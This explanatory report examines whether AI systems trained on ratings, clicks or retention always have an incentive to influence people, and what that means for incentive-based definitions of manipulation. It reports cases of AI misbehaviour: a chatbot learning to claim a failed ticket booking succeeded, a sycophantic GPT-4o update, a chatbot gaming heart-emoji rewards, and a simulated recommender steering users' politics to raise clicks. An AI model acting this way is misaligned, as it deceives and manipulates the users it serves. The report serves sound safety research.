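# Do AI systems trained on approval or engagement always have an incentive to influence people? The overgeneration objection to incentive-based definitions of manipulation

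## Training on human responses and the idea of an incentive

Many AI systems learn from how people respond to them. A video app records which clips its users watch to the end, a company pays people to compare two answers from a chatbot, and the chatbot's own users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers turn these responses into a reward, a number the system is trained to increase. But a system can also change the people who respond to it. It may teach them something, flatter them or leave them with a habit, and some of those changes increase its reward. Some AI safety researchers therefore define or detect manipulation partly by whether a system is rewarded for changing people. The objection is that such a definition covers too much, a fault philosophers call overgeneration. For example, a good AI tutor whose students rate it highly also gains by changing them.

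### Where the reward comes from

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender, a system that picks what each user sees next, for the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. The recommender was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A session starts when a user opens the app. At each request for more videos, eight models score the candidates for things like expected watch time, likes and comments. The trained system decides how much weight each score gets, and the user receives the six videos with the highest totals. The immediate reward is the number of seconds watched plus the number of interactions. A second signal, the time until the user opens the app again, arrives only after they have left, and the system learns to shorten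 it. Specifically, training minimises the sum of γ^(i−1) · T(i) over all sessions i, where T(i) is the gap after session i and γ, set at 0.95, makes later gaps count for a little less. In this formalism the users are the "environment", as the board would be for a program that plays Go. After about a hundred days of live use, people were opening the app 0.45% more often than under the older method, a small change per person on a platform of that size.

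Return visits are hard to use as a reward because they are rare, come late and can't easily be traced to a particular recommendation, as Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Working at Pinterest, they looked for behaviour within a single session that predicts later use. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two preceding weeks, they looked for what distinguished the roughly 4% who went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted the switch; skimming many topics did not, once they allowed for how much each user had seen. They then added saves and deep exploration to the reward. The outcome they were trying to predict was therefore a change in people's habits, from occasional to regular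 use. They acknowledge that the link between these behaviours and returning is a correlation, though their live tests also found gains in retention. Training that aims at clicks, viewing time, return visits or retention, as at Kuaishou and Pinterest, is engagement training.

Language models usually get their reward from a different group of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000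 prompts and was trained to raise its score from the reward model. No human rated these answers. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from versions of the model that had not yet been trained against a reward.

Later methods relax this procedure. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes two. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, so developers need fewer human labels. Approval training is the general name for training a system to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly.

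A chatbot's users can replace the paid raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta fitted a reward model to the heart emoji, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. They chose this signal partly because it correlates with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They then trained a chatbot on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version with no such weight. This method is approval training, but it is close to engagement training because the approval signal was chosen partly for its link to retention.

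Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same idea as a loop in which developers collect conversations with the latest version of a chatbot, sort them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, train on the result, release the new version and start again. They used simulated users, but they point out that user feedback costs a company nothing and that recommenders already learn this way. In one set-up, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and over several rounds the chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through.

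### What an incentive is

Nobody instructed that chatbot to lie about tickets. It learned to lie because lying increased its reward during training. Most of this debate relies on the informal definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023), under which an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives during training, or decreases its loss, the error score that some methods minimise instead. An incentive in this sense is a fact about the training arrangement, just as a shop that pays its clerks commission gives every clerk an incentive to oversell, including those who never do. Safety researchers also have a formal version, which they apply using causal influence diagrams, graphs of a system's decisions, the facts those decisions affect and the reward.

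The designer's aim, the behaviour that training rewards and the system's actual behaviour are separate things, as an episode at OpenAI illustrates. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The designers had not wanted this, and the company's written guidelines for its models discourage it. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal, and users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The update therefore probably changed the incentive, and the behaviour with it, while the designers' aim stayed the same. OpenAI called this an early assessment and thought that several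 changes had combined, so the ratings are only a probable contributor.

Stated aims are generally a poor guide to incentives. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that its goal "isn't to hold your attention", and also that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. These statements are consistent, since people return to useful things and a company can track a number without training on it. But tracking can still affect what a company releases. OpenAI launched the April update in part because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning might push a recommender towards whatever most increases profit, even if its explicit objective covers only short-term measures.

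A system can have an incentive to behave in some way without behaving that way. It may have had too little data or training to discover that the behaviour is rewarded, it may lack the capacity for it, or training may have settled on a strategy that is decent but not the best. A system pursues an incentive when it reliably behaves in the rewarded way.

A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive to influence people. Language models, for example, pick up manipulative phrasing from the novels and web pages they first train on. The informal definition needs care here, because a model trained to predict the next word lowers its loss by reproducing a manipulative speech accurately, so in a sense it has an incentive to produce manipulative text. But its loss doesn't depend on whether the speech moves anyone, and the incentive at issue in this debate is an incentive to change people.

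When the reward model's score was weighted heavily in training, the Meta chatbot began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often left hearts at the end of a warm conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to score farewells highly. If so, a farewell earned reward in training whether or not it would have pleased a real user.

### Why researchers turned to incentives

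People usually think of manipulation as intentional. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), writing at the AI company DeepMind, explain why intent is a poor starting point for AI systems. They were interested in accidental harm that arises when a designer specifies the wrong objective, so the designer will often have meant no harm. The system's own intentions are also hard to establish. Researchers do not know how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and if they asked the system about its intentions, they would not know whether to trust the answer.

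The objective is different, because the developers wrote or fitted it and can often inspect it. When a human manipulates someone, it can be unclear who benefits, and Kenton and colleagues accept that accounts of human manipulation do not standardly require a benefit. For an AI system, they take benefit to mean roughly higher reward or lower loss, so they count a communication as manipulative only if the person's response benefits the system. This requirement also separates manipulation from error. A model may mislead people for many reasons, including chance, and developers cannot remove them all, but they can change what benefits the system.

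Focusing on incentives is also practical because one can examine an incentive before release, whereas detecting manipulation in a deployed recommender is much harder. Carroll and colleagues note that the large platforms keep their systems closed and that a company has little reason to let outsiders publish embarrassing findings about it. They expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, so that changing the incentives could prevent it. But they caution that inspecting the objective alone is often not enough, and that developers need to look at the whole training set-up, including the data.

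Incentives are only one of four dimensions along which Carroll and colleagues sort the notions of manipulation in the literature:

- Incentives: does training reward the system for changing people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological states?
- Intent: can one understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective?
- Covertness: to what degree is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them?
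- Harm: does the influence leave the person worse off than they would otherwise have been?

A definition can use any combination of these conditions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommended the first three to European legislators as a way of identifying "purposefully manipulative techniques". The simplest definition, which this report calls the incentive test, uses only the first. It counts a system as manipulative if the system has an incentive to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Most published proposals require more. Kenton and colleagues add a clause about how the influence works. Even the strictest view that Carroll and colleagues report, on which all influence of a certain kind is manipulative whether or not it harms anyone, covers only intentional influence. The incentive test is useful because it shows how well an incentive alone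 distinguishes manipulative systems from others, and so how much the other conditions would have to add.

### Overgeneration and the objection

Suppose someone defines a burglar as a person who gets into a house without using a key. This definition overgenerates, meaning that it includes cases that don't belong under the concept, such as a dinner guest whose host opens the door, or a teenager who has locked herself out and climbs through her own bedroom window. It also undergenerates, because it leaves out a burglar who uses a stolen key. The obvious repair is to add a condition, but not every condition helps. Adding "without the occupier's permission" excludes the guest, and permission can be checked without first deciding who is a burglar. Adding "in the way that burglars do" gets every case right, but only someone who already knows which cases are burglaries can apply it.

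The overgeneration objection is that the incentive test classifies every system trained on human responses as manipulative. A system trained on ratings, clicks or return visits gets its reward from what people do, or from a model of what they would do. What people do depends on their beliefs, desires, feelings and habits. If the system's outputs can affect any of these, some of the possible changes will bring in more reward, so the system has an incentive to cause them. Williams and colleagues state the premise in a strong form: systems that maximise a reward signal are "inherently incentivized to influence the source of that signal". The test therefore classifies as manipulative both a feed that keeps a fourteen-year-old scrolling until three in the morning by wearing down her resolve to stop and a maths tutor that gets high ratings because its pupils are no longer afraid of fractions. Both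 systems gain by changing the people who supply their reward. Because the test depends only on this, any ground it gives for objecting to the feed applies equally to the tutor.

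## The argument from human feedback to an incentive to influence

The argument behind the objection has five steps:

1. The system's reward depends on how people respond to it.
2. How people respond depends on their states, meaning what they believe, want, feel and habitually do.
3. The system's outputs change those states.
4. So the system can gain reward by changing people's states, and therefore has an incentive to change them.
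5. So, if an incentive to change people is enough for manipulation, the system is manipulative.

People who raise the objection accept the first four steps and reject the "if" in step 5, the incentive test. The objection therefore applies only where step 4 holds. If step 4 holds for every system trained on ratings, clicks or retention, the incentive test classifies all of them as manipulative. If it holds only for some, the test does distinguish between systems, though perhaps not correctly.

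Step 2 is hard to doubt, and some direct evidence for it comes from chatbots. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examines which features of a chatbot's answers were associated with higher reward from users whose feedback the chatbot could game. In one environment, reward correlated mainly with how well an answer fitted the user's beliefs. Among users who wanted encouragement for what they were doing, hedging and deflection were associated with lower reward, and questions with higher reward. The analysis does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of which answers the models happened to produce. It also concerns beliefs and wishes users already had, so it supports step 2 but does not settle step 3.

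Step 4 does not follow from the steps before it. Suppose a film service's thrillers leave viewers tense for an hour, while the viewers' ratings depend only on which directors they like. The service changes people's states and its reward depends on their states, but the state it changes doesn't affect its reward. Even where it is the same state, changing it may lose more reward than it gains. Causal influence diagrams can be used to check for the first gap, but they are less useful for the second.

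### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three types of node. A decision node represents what the system chooses, a utility node represents the reward, and structure nodes represent other relevant facts, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means one node directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means the system can observe the fact before choosing. Arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of the reward.

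In the main example, an algorithm chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's later opinions. The designers want the algorithm to use the direct effect. They don't want it to get clicks by changing opinions, for instance by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

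An older notion, the value of control, covers every variable that the system would benefit from setting at will, including those it cannot affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always have this kind of incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an instrumental control incentive, which covers only what the system can do through its own decision.

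Let U be the total reward and X some variable, such as the user's opinion. Suppose the system follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing that gives the highest expected reward. Now imagine that everything stays as it is except X, which takes the value it would have had if the system had made some other decision d. Call the resulting reward U(X_d). Given what the system observes, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

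E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative decision d, where E stands for the expected value. In words, the system's decision makes a difference to its reward by way of X.

Carey and colleagues illustrate a slightly earlier version of the definition with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both the decision and attendance affect test results. The test for an incentive to influence attendance is to imagine that the lecture is not online but attendance is what it would have been if it were. If the expected test results change, the incentive exists. The lecturer has no such incentive to influence how many students are ill, since the decision does not affect illness. Nobody would call this lecturer manipulative for caring about attendance, so the example used to explain the definition is itself a case of harmless influence.

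Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) from the decision through X to the reward. In the recommender diagram, such a path runs through the user's later opinions. In the film example, no such path runs through tension.

Here, "admits" means that some choice of numbers creates an incentive. If there is no path, then either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the reward, so no choice of numbers will create one. If there is a path, the theorem guarantees only that at least one choice will. The proof in Carey and colleagues constructs such a case. Every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1, and giving X the value it would have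 had under decision 0 lowers the reward from 1 to 0. This case is built to produce an incentive, and an actual recommender may be nothing like it.

### A tutor whose reward is the next rating

Suppose an AI tutor can either explain a method or set an easy repeat of an exercise that the student has already done. Afterwards the student either understands the method or is confused, and then gives a thumbs-up or not. A student who understands approves with probability 0.8, and a confused one with probability 0.4. Explaining produces understanding with probability 0.5, and the easy repeat with probability 0.1. The tutor's reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are:

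- Explaining: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60
- Easy repeat: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

The optimal policy is to explain, which gives an expected reward of 0.60. The definition compares this with a case where the tutor still explains, but the student's chance of understanding is what it would have been after the easy repeat, 0.1 instead of 0.5. Because the rating depends only on whether she understands, the expected reward drops to 0.44. The tutor therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the student's understanding. The difference in reward is the increase in her chance of understanding multiplied by the increase in expected reward when she understands: (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.16.

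The same model can describe a second app if the two states are relabeled from "understands" and "is confused" to "depends on the app" and "can manage without it". A dependent student approves with probability 0.8, and an independent one with probability 0.4. Giving a finished answer produces dependence with probability 0.5, and giving a hint does so with probability 0.1. The expected rewards are again 0.60 and 0.44. The arrows in the diagram and the size of the incentive are also the same. Any test that uses only the diagram, the probabilities and the rewards must therefore classify both apps the same way.

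Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) report something similar about their own, more elaborate models in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. When they keep the mathematics of an example and change only the story, influence that looked illegitimate can look desirable. They infer that the formal structure may sometimes not be enough to determine how a system should behave.

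The two apps differ once the diagram includes an exam that the student sits without the app, because understanding raises her mark and dependence lowers it. But the exam isn't part of the reward, so adding it doesn't change the incentive. A definition that used the exam result would depend on whether the influence leaves the student worse off, which is a condition about harm.

### When a path is not enough

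The tutor's incentive depends on its particular numbers. If students approve of everything, or if neither option teaches them anything, one factor in the product is zero and the incentive disappears. This alone is a weak defence of the incentive test, because exact zeros must be rare. A tutor that raised the chance of understanding by one in a thousand would still have an incentive, worth 0.0004 of a thumbs-up.

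The graphical criterion treats that tutor and the original one alike. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. They also note that the analyst must know the causal relationships beforehand. This is easier for the parts the developers designed than for what goes on in a user's head.

Weak influence also matters in practice because influencing people usually takes effort. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues expect that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, since doing so may be impossible or too difficult to be worthwhile. Even for systems that can influence people with little effort, they claim only that such incentives will "often" exist.

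A reward penalty for teaching can remove the incentive to teach under the informal definition but leave it in place under the formal one. Suppose students find explanations tedious, which lowers their approval by 0.2 whether or not they understand. Explaining now has an expected reward of 0.40, while the easy repeat still has 0.44, so the optimal tutor sets the easy repeat. On the informal definition, this tutor has no incentive to teach, because teaching would lower its reward. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because if it set the easy repeat but the student had the same chance of understanding as after an explanation, the expected reward would rise from 0.44 to 0.60. The formal definition requires only that the student's state affect the reward, even if explaining would lower the reward overall.

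The claim that these systems "always" have an incentive to influence people is nearly right for the formal notion wherever the diagram contains a path, but wrong for the informal notion wherever influence would reduce the system's net reward. Anyone defending the incentive test should therefore prefer the informal notion. They would then need to estimate how people would respond, because they could no longer determine the answer from a diagram alone.

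### Three training arrangements

Whether a path exists at all depends on how the developers train the system. The argument fits engagement training best. At Kuaishou, the reward comes from viewers' return visits, and the system keeps learning from those same viewers, so a path runs from the videos through the viewers' habits to the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe that changes in users' preferences are part of such a system's environment, and that the system must implicitly model them, like the rest of it, to do well.

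The argument is harder to apply to a chatbot retrained on its users' ratings. In each round, the developers train the new version on conversations they have already collected, so nothing it does during training can affect a user. The chatbot's answers can affect its training only across rounds, by changing users' states and so the ratings that go into the next round's data. Even then, training mostly credits an answer with the rating that followed it. It therefore directly reinforces flattery that gets an immediate thumbs-up, but not an answer that makes someone rate more generously next month, unless the developers link the two conversations.

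In 2024, Carroll, Foote and colleagues described a version of this arrangement in which users rate every reply and training maximises the total over the conversation. They were not aware that it was common. Retraining in rounds, at least, seems widespread. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback.

OpenAI used the last arrangement for InstructGPT, with a frozen reward model in place of the raters. No person responds to anything during that training, so no path from the system's outputs to its reward runs through the state of a user or rater. Step 1 of the argument is therefore false for this stage, and so the claim that every approval-trained system has an incentive to change the people it talks to is also false.

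But the reward model has learned from people whom the answers did affect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest thinking of a rater as someone who starts each comparison in roughly the same state, reads the answers, and judges them in whatever state the reading leaves them, though they admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change. On this view, if flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts swayed the raters, the reward model will score such answers highly, and training will produce more of them even though there is no longer a rater to sway. End users then receive answers suited to swaying people like the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives formal conditions under which the preference data skew the reward and the skewed reward shifts the model's behaviour.

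Carey and colleagues warn in general terms that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. The frozen score is a proxy for a rater's favourable state of mind. Applied strictly, the incentive test therefore undergenerates, because it doesn't count a flattering chatbot trained in this way as manipulative. One could widen the test to include incentives to produce whatever would have moved the raters. The wider test would cover the flattering chatbot, but also any patient, clear chatbot whose explanations the raters liked because they had learned something from them.

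Everitt and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement as a safety measure. Developers could reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the reward, but the system would still be rewarded for picking posts the user likes. The predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts, so the developers could train the predictor on how many clicks each post gets when offered individually or, in the version by Carey and colleagues, on data from users who each saw a single post. This recommender learns from human responses but has no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions, so it is a practical counterexample to the claim that such systems always have an incentive to influence people.

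### Influence compared with inaction

The redesigned recommender may still change people a great deal. If someone originally liked angry political videos, it will show them angry political videos, with whatever effect those have. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a definition of influence incentives that includes such effects.

In their model, a person has at each moment a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how they would evaluate the system's actions, possibly including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, which assigns a value to what the system does, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The baseline is inaction. The authors ask how θ would have developed if the system had done nothing at every step, and say that a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses θ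 might take. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy π* does this:

P(θ₀, …, θ_(H−1) | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction)

Here H is the number of steps over which the system maximises its reward. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's development unchanged, the system has no incentive in this sense.

The formula does not require the system to gain anything from the change. The paper gives the example of a system rewarded only for behaving randomly. Its optimal policy is to act at random, and if those actions happen to alter people's preferences, the definition counts an incentive for influence. The system would have no instrumental control incentive, because changing people's preferences does not help it earn reward. The paper deliberately uses the wider definition. Earlier work had assumed that accidental side effects are generally less worrying than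 influence that benefits the system, but the paper cites a simulated recommender for which this assumption did not seem to hold.

They describe their definition as broader than those based on causal influence diagrams. It is broader in covering side effects, but it misses some cases that the diagram-based definitions include. The tutor with tedious explanations is one such case if students left alone come to understand the method with probability 0.1, the same as after the easy repeat. The optimal tutor then leaves their understanding exactly as inaction would have. It has no incentive for influence under the 2024 definition, but it still has an instrumental control incentive.

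Carroll, Foote and colleagues do not offer this as a definition of manipulation. If someone used it as one, it would make overgeneration worse, because it drops Kenton and colleagues' requirement that the system benefit.

### A theorem about long horizons

The same paper has the closest thing in this literature to a proof of "always". Carroll, Foote and colleagues claim that, under weak conditions, a system that maximises the reward people give from moment to moment will always have incentives for influence if it looks far enough ahead. Their Theorem 1 gives the conditions. The person has only two possible states, an original one and an influenced one, and begins in the original. There are finitely many situations and actions, and nothing happens by chance. The person moves to the influenced state only if the system takes a particular action in a situation that it is able to reach, and the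 move is permanent. Finally,

r̄(influenced) − max r̄(never influenced) > ε

where r̄ is the average reward per step over an unlimited future. The first term is what some policy earns from the influenced person, the second is the most that any policy earns while leaving the person in the original state, and ε is a positive margin. If all this holds, then for a sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy influences the person.

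A system may lose reward by reaching and taking the influence action, but the loss is finite and happens once, while the advantage afterwards recurs at every step. If influencing someone loses the system 30 units of reward and then brings in one extra unit a day, the system recovers the loss after thirty days. It will therefore influence the person if it looks ahead for a year, but not if it looks ahead for only a week.

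The theorem depends mainly on the inequality, which assumes that the influenced person is a better source of reward. Step 4 of the original argument was meant to show this. The premise missing between steps 3 and 4 is therefore that the system can bring about some state that yields more reward than the states it would otherwise leave people in. This is very plausible for a chatbot that talks with someone for hours about anything, since it would be surprising if none of the many ways of changing a person raised the ratings they give. It is much less plausible for a spelling checker that learns from which corrections people accept.

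The other conditions are also stricter than real life, since people have more than two states and can return to earlier ones. But another example in the paper shows that influence can raise the system's total rating even when the effect is temporary. A person in their original state gives the system 5 when it does nothing and 0 when it tries to influence them. In the influenced state, which wears off as soon as the system stops, they give 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influence. Over ten steps, a system that never acts receives 50. A system that influences the person at every step except the last receives 0, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of 185. The person would rather be left alone in both states, so the system gains only because the influenced person gives higher ratings in general.

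Like the tutor calculation, the theorem applies equally to good and bad changes. A pupil who comes to enjoy maths for life and rates every later lesson more highly could satisfy the inequality, and so could a user who develops a lasting compulsion.

### Shorter horizons

If long horizons create incentives to influence people, shortening them looks like a remedy. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues adapt a diagram by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a recommender chooses posts at each step, the user's state changes, and the recommender receives a reward. If the system maximises the sum of all rewards, a path runs from today's posts through tomorrow's state to tomorrow's reward. If it maximises only today's reward, tomorrow's reward is no longer a utility node, so the path no longer leads to anything the system maximises.

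A short horizon also prevents the system from learning slow forms of influence. No recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, and training that counts only ten steps cannot reward a type of influence that takes twenty. Even when influence is possible within the horizon, too few steps may remain to make up for the reward lost in achieving it.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. The tutor in the example looks only one rating ahead and still gains by teaching. A short horizon can also make clickbait worse. A misleading headline earns a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces clicks later. A system that counts only the next click has an incentive to use such headlines, while one with a longer horizon also counts the later losses and may stop. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube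 explored longer horizons. They add that the same change can create an incentive to encourage addictive use, which takes longer to bring about.

An incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 with each further step. With a horizon of one step, the influence is impossible. From two to five steps it is possible but gives less total reward than leaving the person alone, from six to fifteen it is optimal, and from sixteen onwards it no longer is. No single horizon removes every incentive of this kind, and which ones remain depends on how quickly people change and how long the change lasts.

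It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender ranked videos by predicted watch time over a whole session. Such a system looks only one recommendation ahead, always choosing the video with the highest prediction. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that if the company keeps retraining the predictor on what users did under the latest version, each round improves the system as reinforcement learning would. With accurate enough predictions, they argue, it ends up choosing whatever is best over the entire session. Real platforms will fall short of this because the predictions are imperfect, users' tastes drift, and other filters affect which videos are shown. Still, they suggest treating the effective horizon as the longest one in the metrics that the system optimises. On that view, a company can't rule out incentives for slow influence just because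 its recommender scores one video at a time.

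## Useful systems that the incentive test counts as manipulative

Many systems that learn from people's responses have an incentive to influence those people, though some do not. Classifying the ones that do as manipulative depends on step 5, the claim that having the incentive is enough for manipulation. The clearest counterexamples are systems that people use because they want to change.

### Systems that people use in order to change

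Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order in which students do mathematics exercises. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning to improve learning outcomes, perhaps measured by a test at the end of the course. The software earns reward by changing what students believe about fractions, so it counts as manipulative under the incentive test. A badly chosen reward doesn't explain this result, because the reward measures what the students came for, unlike the tutor's thumbs-ups, which could increase without students learning more.

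Carroll and colleagues add that this software would be more or less useless if it did not pursue its incentive. That is slightly too strong, since students would still learn something from doing the exercises in random order. But any benefit over a random order comes from choosing exercises for their effect on the student.

A therapy chatbot is a similar case. Suppose its developers reward it when users report fewer symptoms of depression on a weekly questionnaire. The chatbot then has an incentive to change how users feel and what they believe about themselves. It could earn the reward in objectionable ways, such as making users too embarrassed to report their symptoms. But the incentive test would count it as manipulative even if it only ever helped people recover, because recovery also raises the reward.

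People sometimes ask for the change explicitly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics. They also suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. If the reward depended on how closely next month's use matched the answer, the recommender would have an incentive to change the habits of everyone who wanted to cut down. They caution that a platform's interests can conflict with such requests and that it may be wrong to satisfy some of them. Still, it is odd to call a recommender manipulative for helping someone spend less time on a platform at their own request.

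A news service is a weaker counterexample. Carroll and colleagues count it as a benefit when a news recommender updates people's beliefs and keeps them informed. If readers who understand one stage of a court case come back more often to follow the next, a service trained on return visits has an incentive to change their beliefs. But the service could inform readers without this incentive. If it only picked stories that suited their existing interests, they would still end up better informed as a by-product. The exercise software, the therapy chatbot and the habit-changing recommender have no such alternative, because their purpose is to change their users.

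### Whether anyone holds that all intentional influence is manipulative

Carroll and colleagues use the mathematics example to argue against an approach they call more conservative, which counts all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it causes harm. They attribute this approach to two papers, one by Krueger and colleagues and one by Evans and Kasirzadeh.

The overgeneration objection does not fit *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) well. The paper studies algorithms that change the data they later receive, for example by changing which people use a service or what those people like. Krueger and colleagues write that such shifts "are not inherently bad, and are sometimes even desirable". Their example is a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the drivers brake and the predicted crash doesn't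 happen, so the system has changed people's behaviour and made its own prediction false. In their view, this system differs from a news recommender that makes its readers more predictable, because fewer collisions were the goal, whereas the recommender was supposed to predict the interests of the readers it had.

They do want to keep recommenders from pursuing incentives to change users' preferences, which is presumably what Carroll and colleagues had in mind. But this is a recommendation about how to build one kind of system. They also say they don't want to prevent preferences from changing "naturally", for instance through good arguments or evidence.

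The attribution fits the other paper better. Carroll and colleagues cited a 2021 version. The version published later, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), gives two definitions for "user tampering" by recommenders of news and social media posts, neither of which mentions harm. A recommender can learn user tampering if it can affect the user's underlying interests or opinions and would gain reward by doing so. It exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations had not affected the user's preferences.

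They demonstrate the behaviour they are worried about in a simulation, where a recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They assumed that posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, and so more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence inferring their leanings, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks, and later recommended left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click on. It learned to use this kind of tampering on every type of user except the centrist.

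The definition covers much more than what most people would call manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob has seen his friends in the cover photos. Suppose a recommender learned that a few well-written explanatory pieces would give people like Bob a lasting interest in politics, after which they would read far more. The recommender would be exploiting user tampering, even if Bob was later grateful.

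Kasirzadeh and Evans classify all influence of this kind together, but only for media recommenders, and Krueger and colleagues don't. Neither paper claims that mathematics software is manipulative, but anyone who wants to apply the incentive test to AI systems in general has to accept that conclusion or find a way to avoid it. The two main responses are to accept a broad definition on safety grounds, or to use incentives only to design systems and not to define manipulation.

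### Accepting a broad definition

Kenton and colleagues choose a broad definition in their 2021 paper on language agents, AI systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, an agent's communication is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. The person registers something from the agent.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the agent.
3. The response results from at least one of three causes: the agent's message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure because the agent would impose a cost for not doing what it said.

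The alternatives in the third condition come from rival philosophical accounts of manipulation. An account based on trickery covers false beliefs and misplaced emotions but leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. An account based on pressure leaves out some tricks. Kenton and colleagues accept any of the three causes, so each account's gaps are covered by the others. They don't require the agent to intend anything, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

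The benefit condition is close to the incentive test, but the third condition makes the definition narrower than the test. If a pupil gives a thumbs-up to a tutor who explains why three quarters is more than two thirds, the tutor meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the pupil has followed the reasoning, has acquired a true belief and is under no pressure.

Other useful behaviour does meet the definition. The tutor might tell a nervous pupil that she is nearly there when she isn't, which gives her a false belief and keeps her working. A therapy chatbot might calm someone with a slow breathing exercise, which arguably doesn't work through deliberation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers stories that play on emotions, jokes that briefly make the listener believe something false, and entertainment with plot twists. They suggest that some of these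 might not count if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment, but they accept that this breadth is "a notable downside".

For systems trained on approval, the benefit condition also divides these cases strangely. Suppose a chatbot tells a sad story that moves the reader. If the reader gives it a thumbs-up, the response benefits the chatbot, and the story counts as manipulative. If the reader is just as moved but resents it and gives a thumbs-down, the same story doesn't count, because the response doesn't benefit the chatbot.

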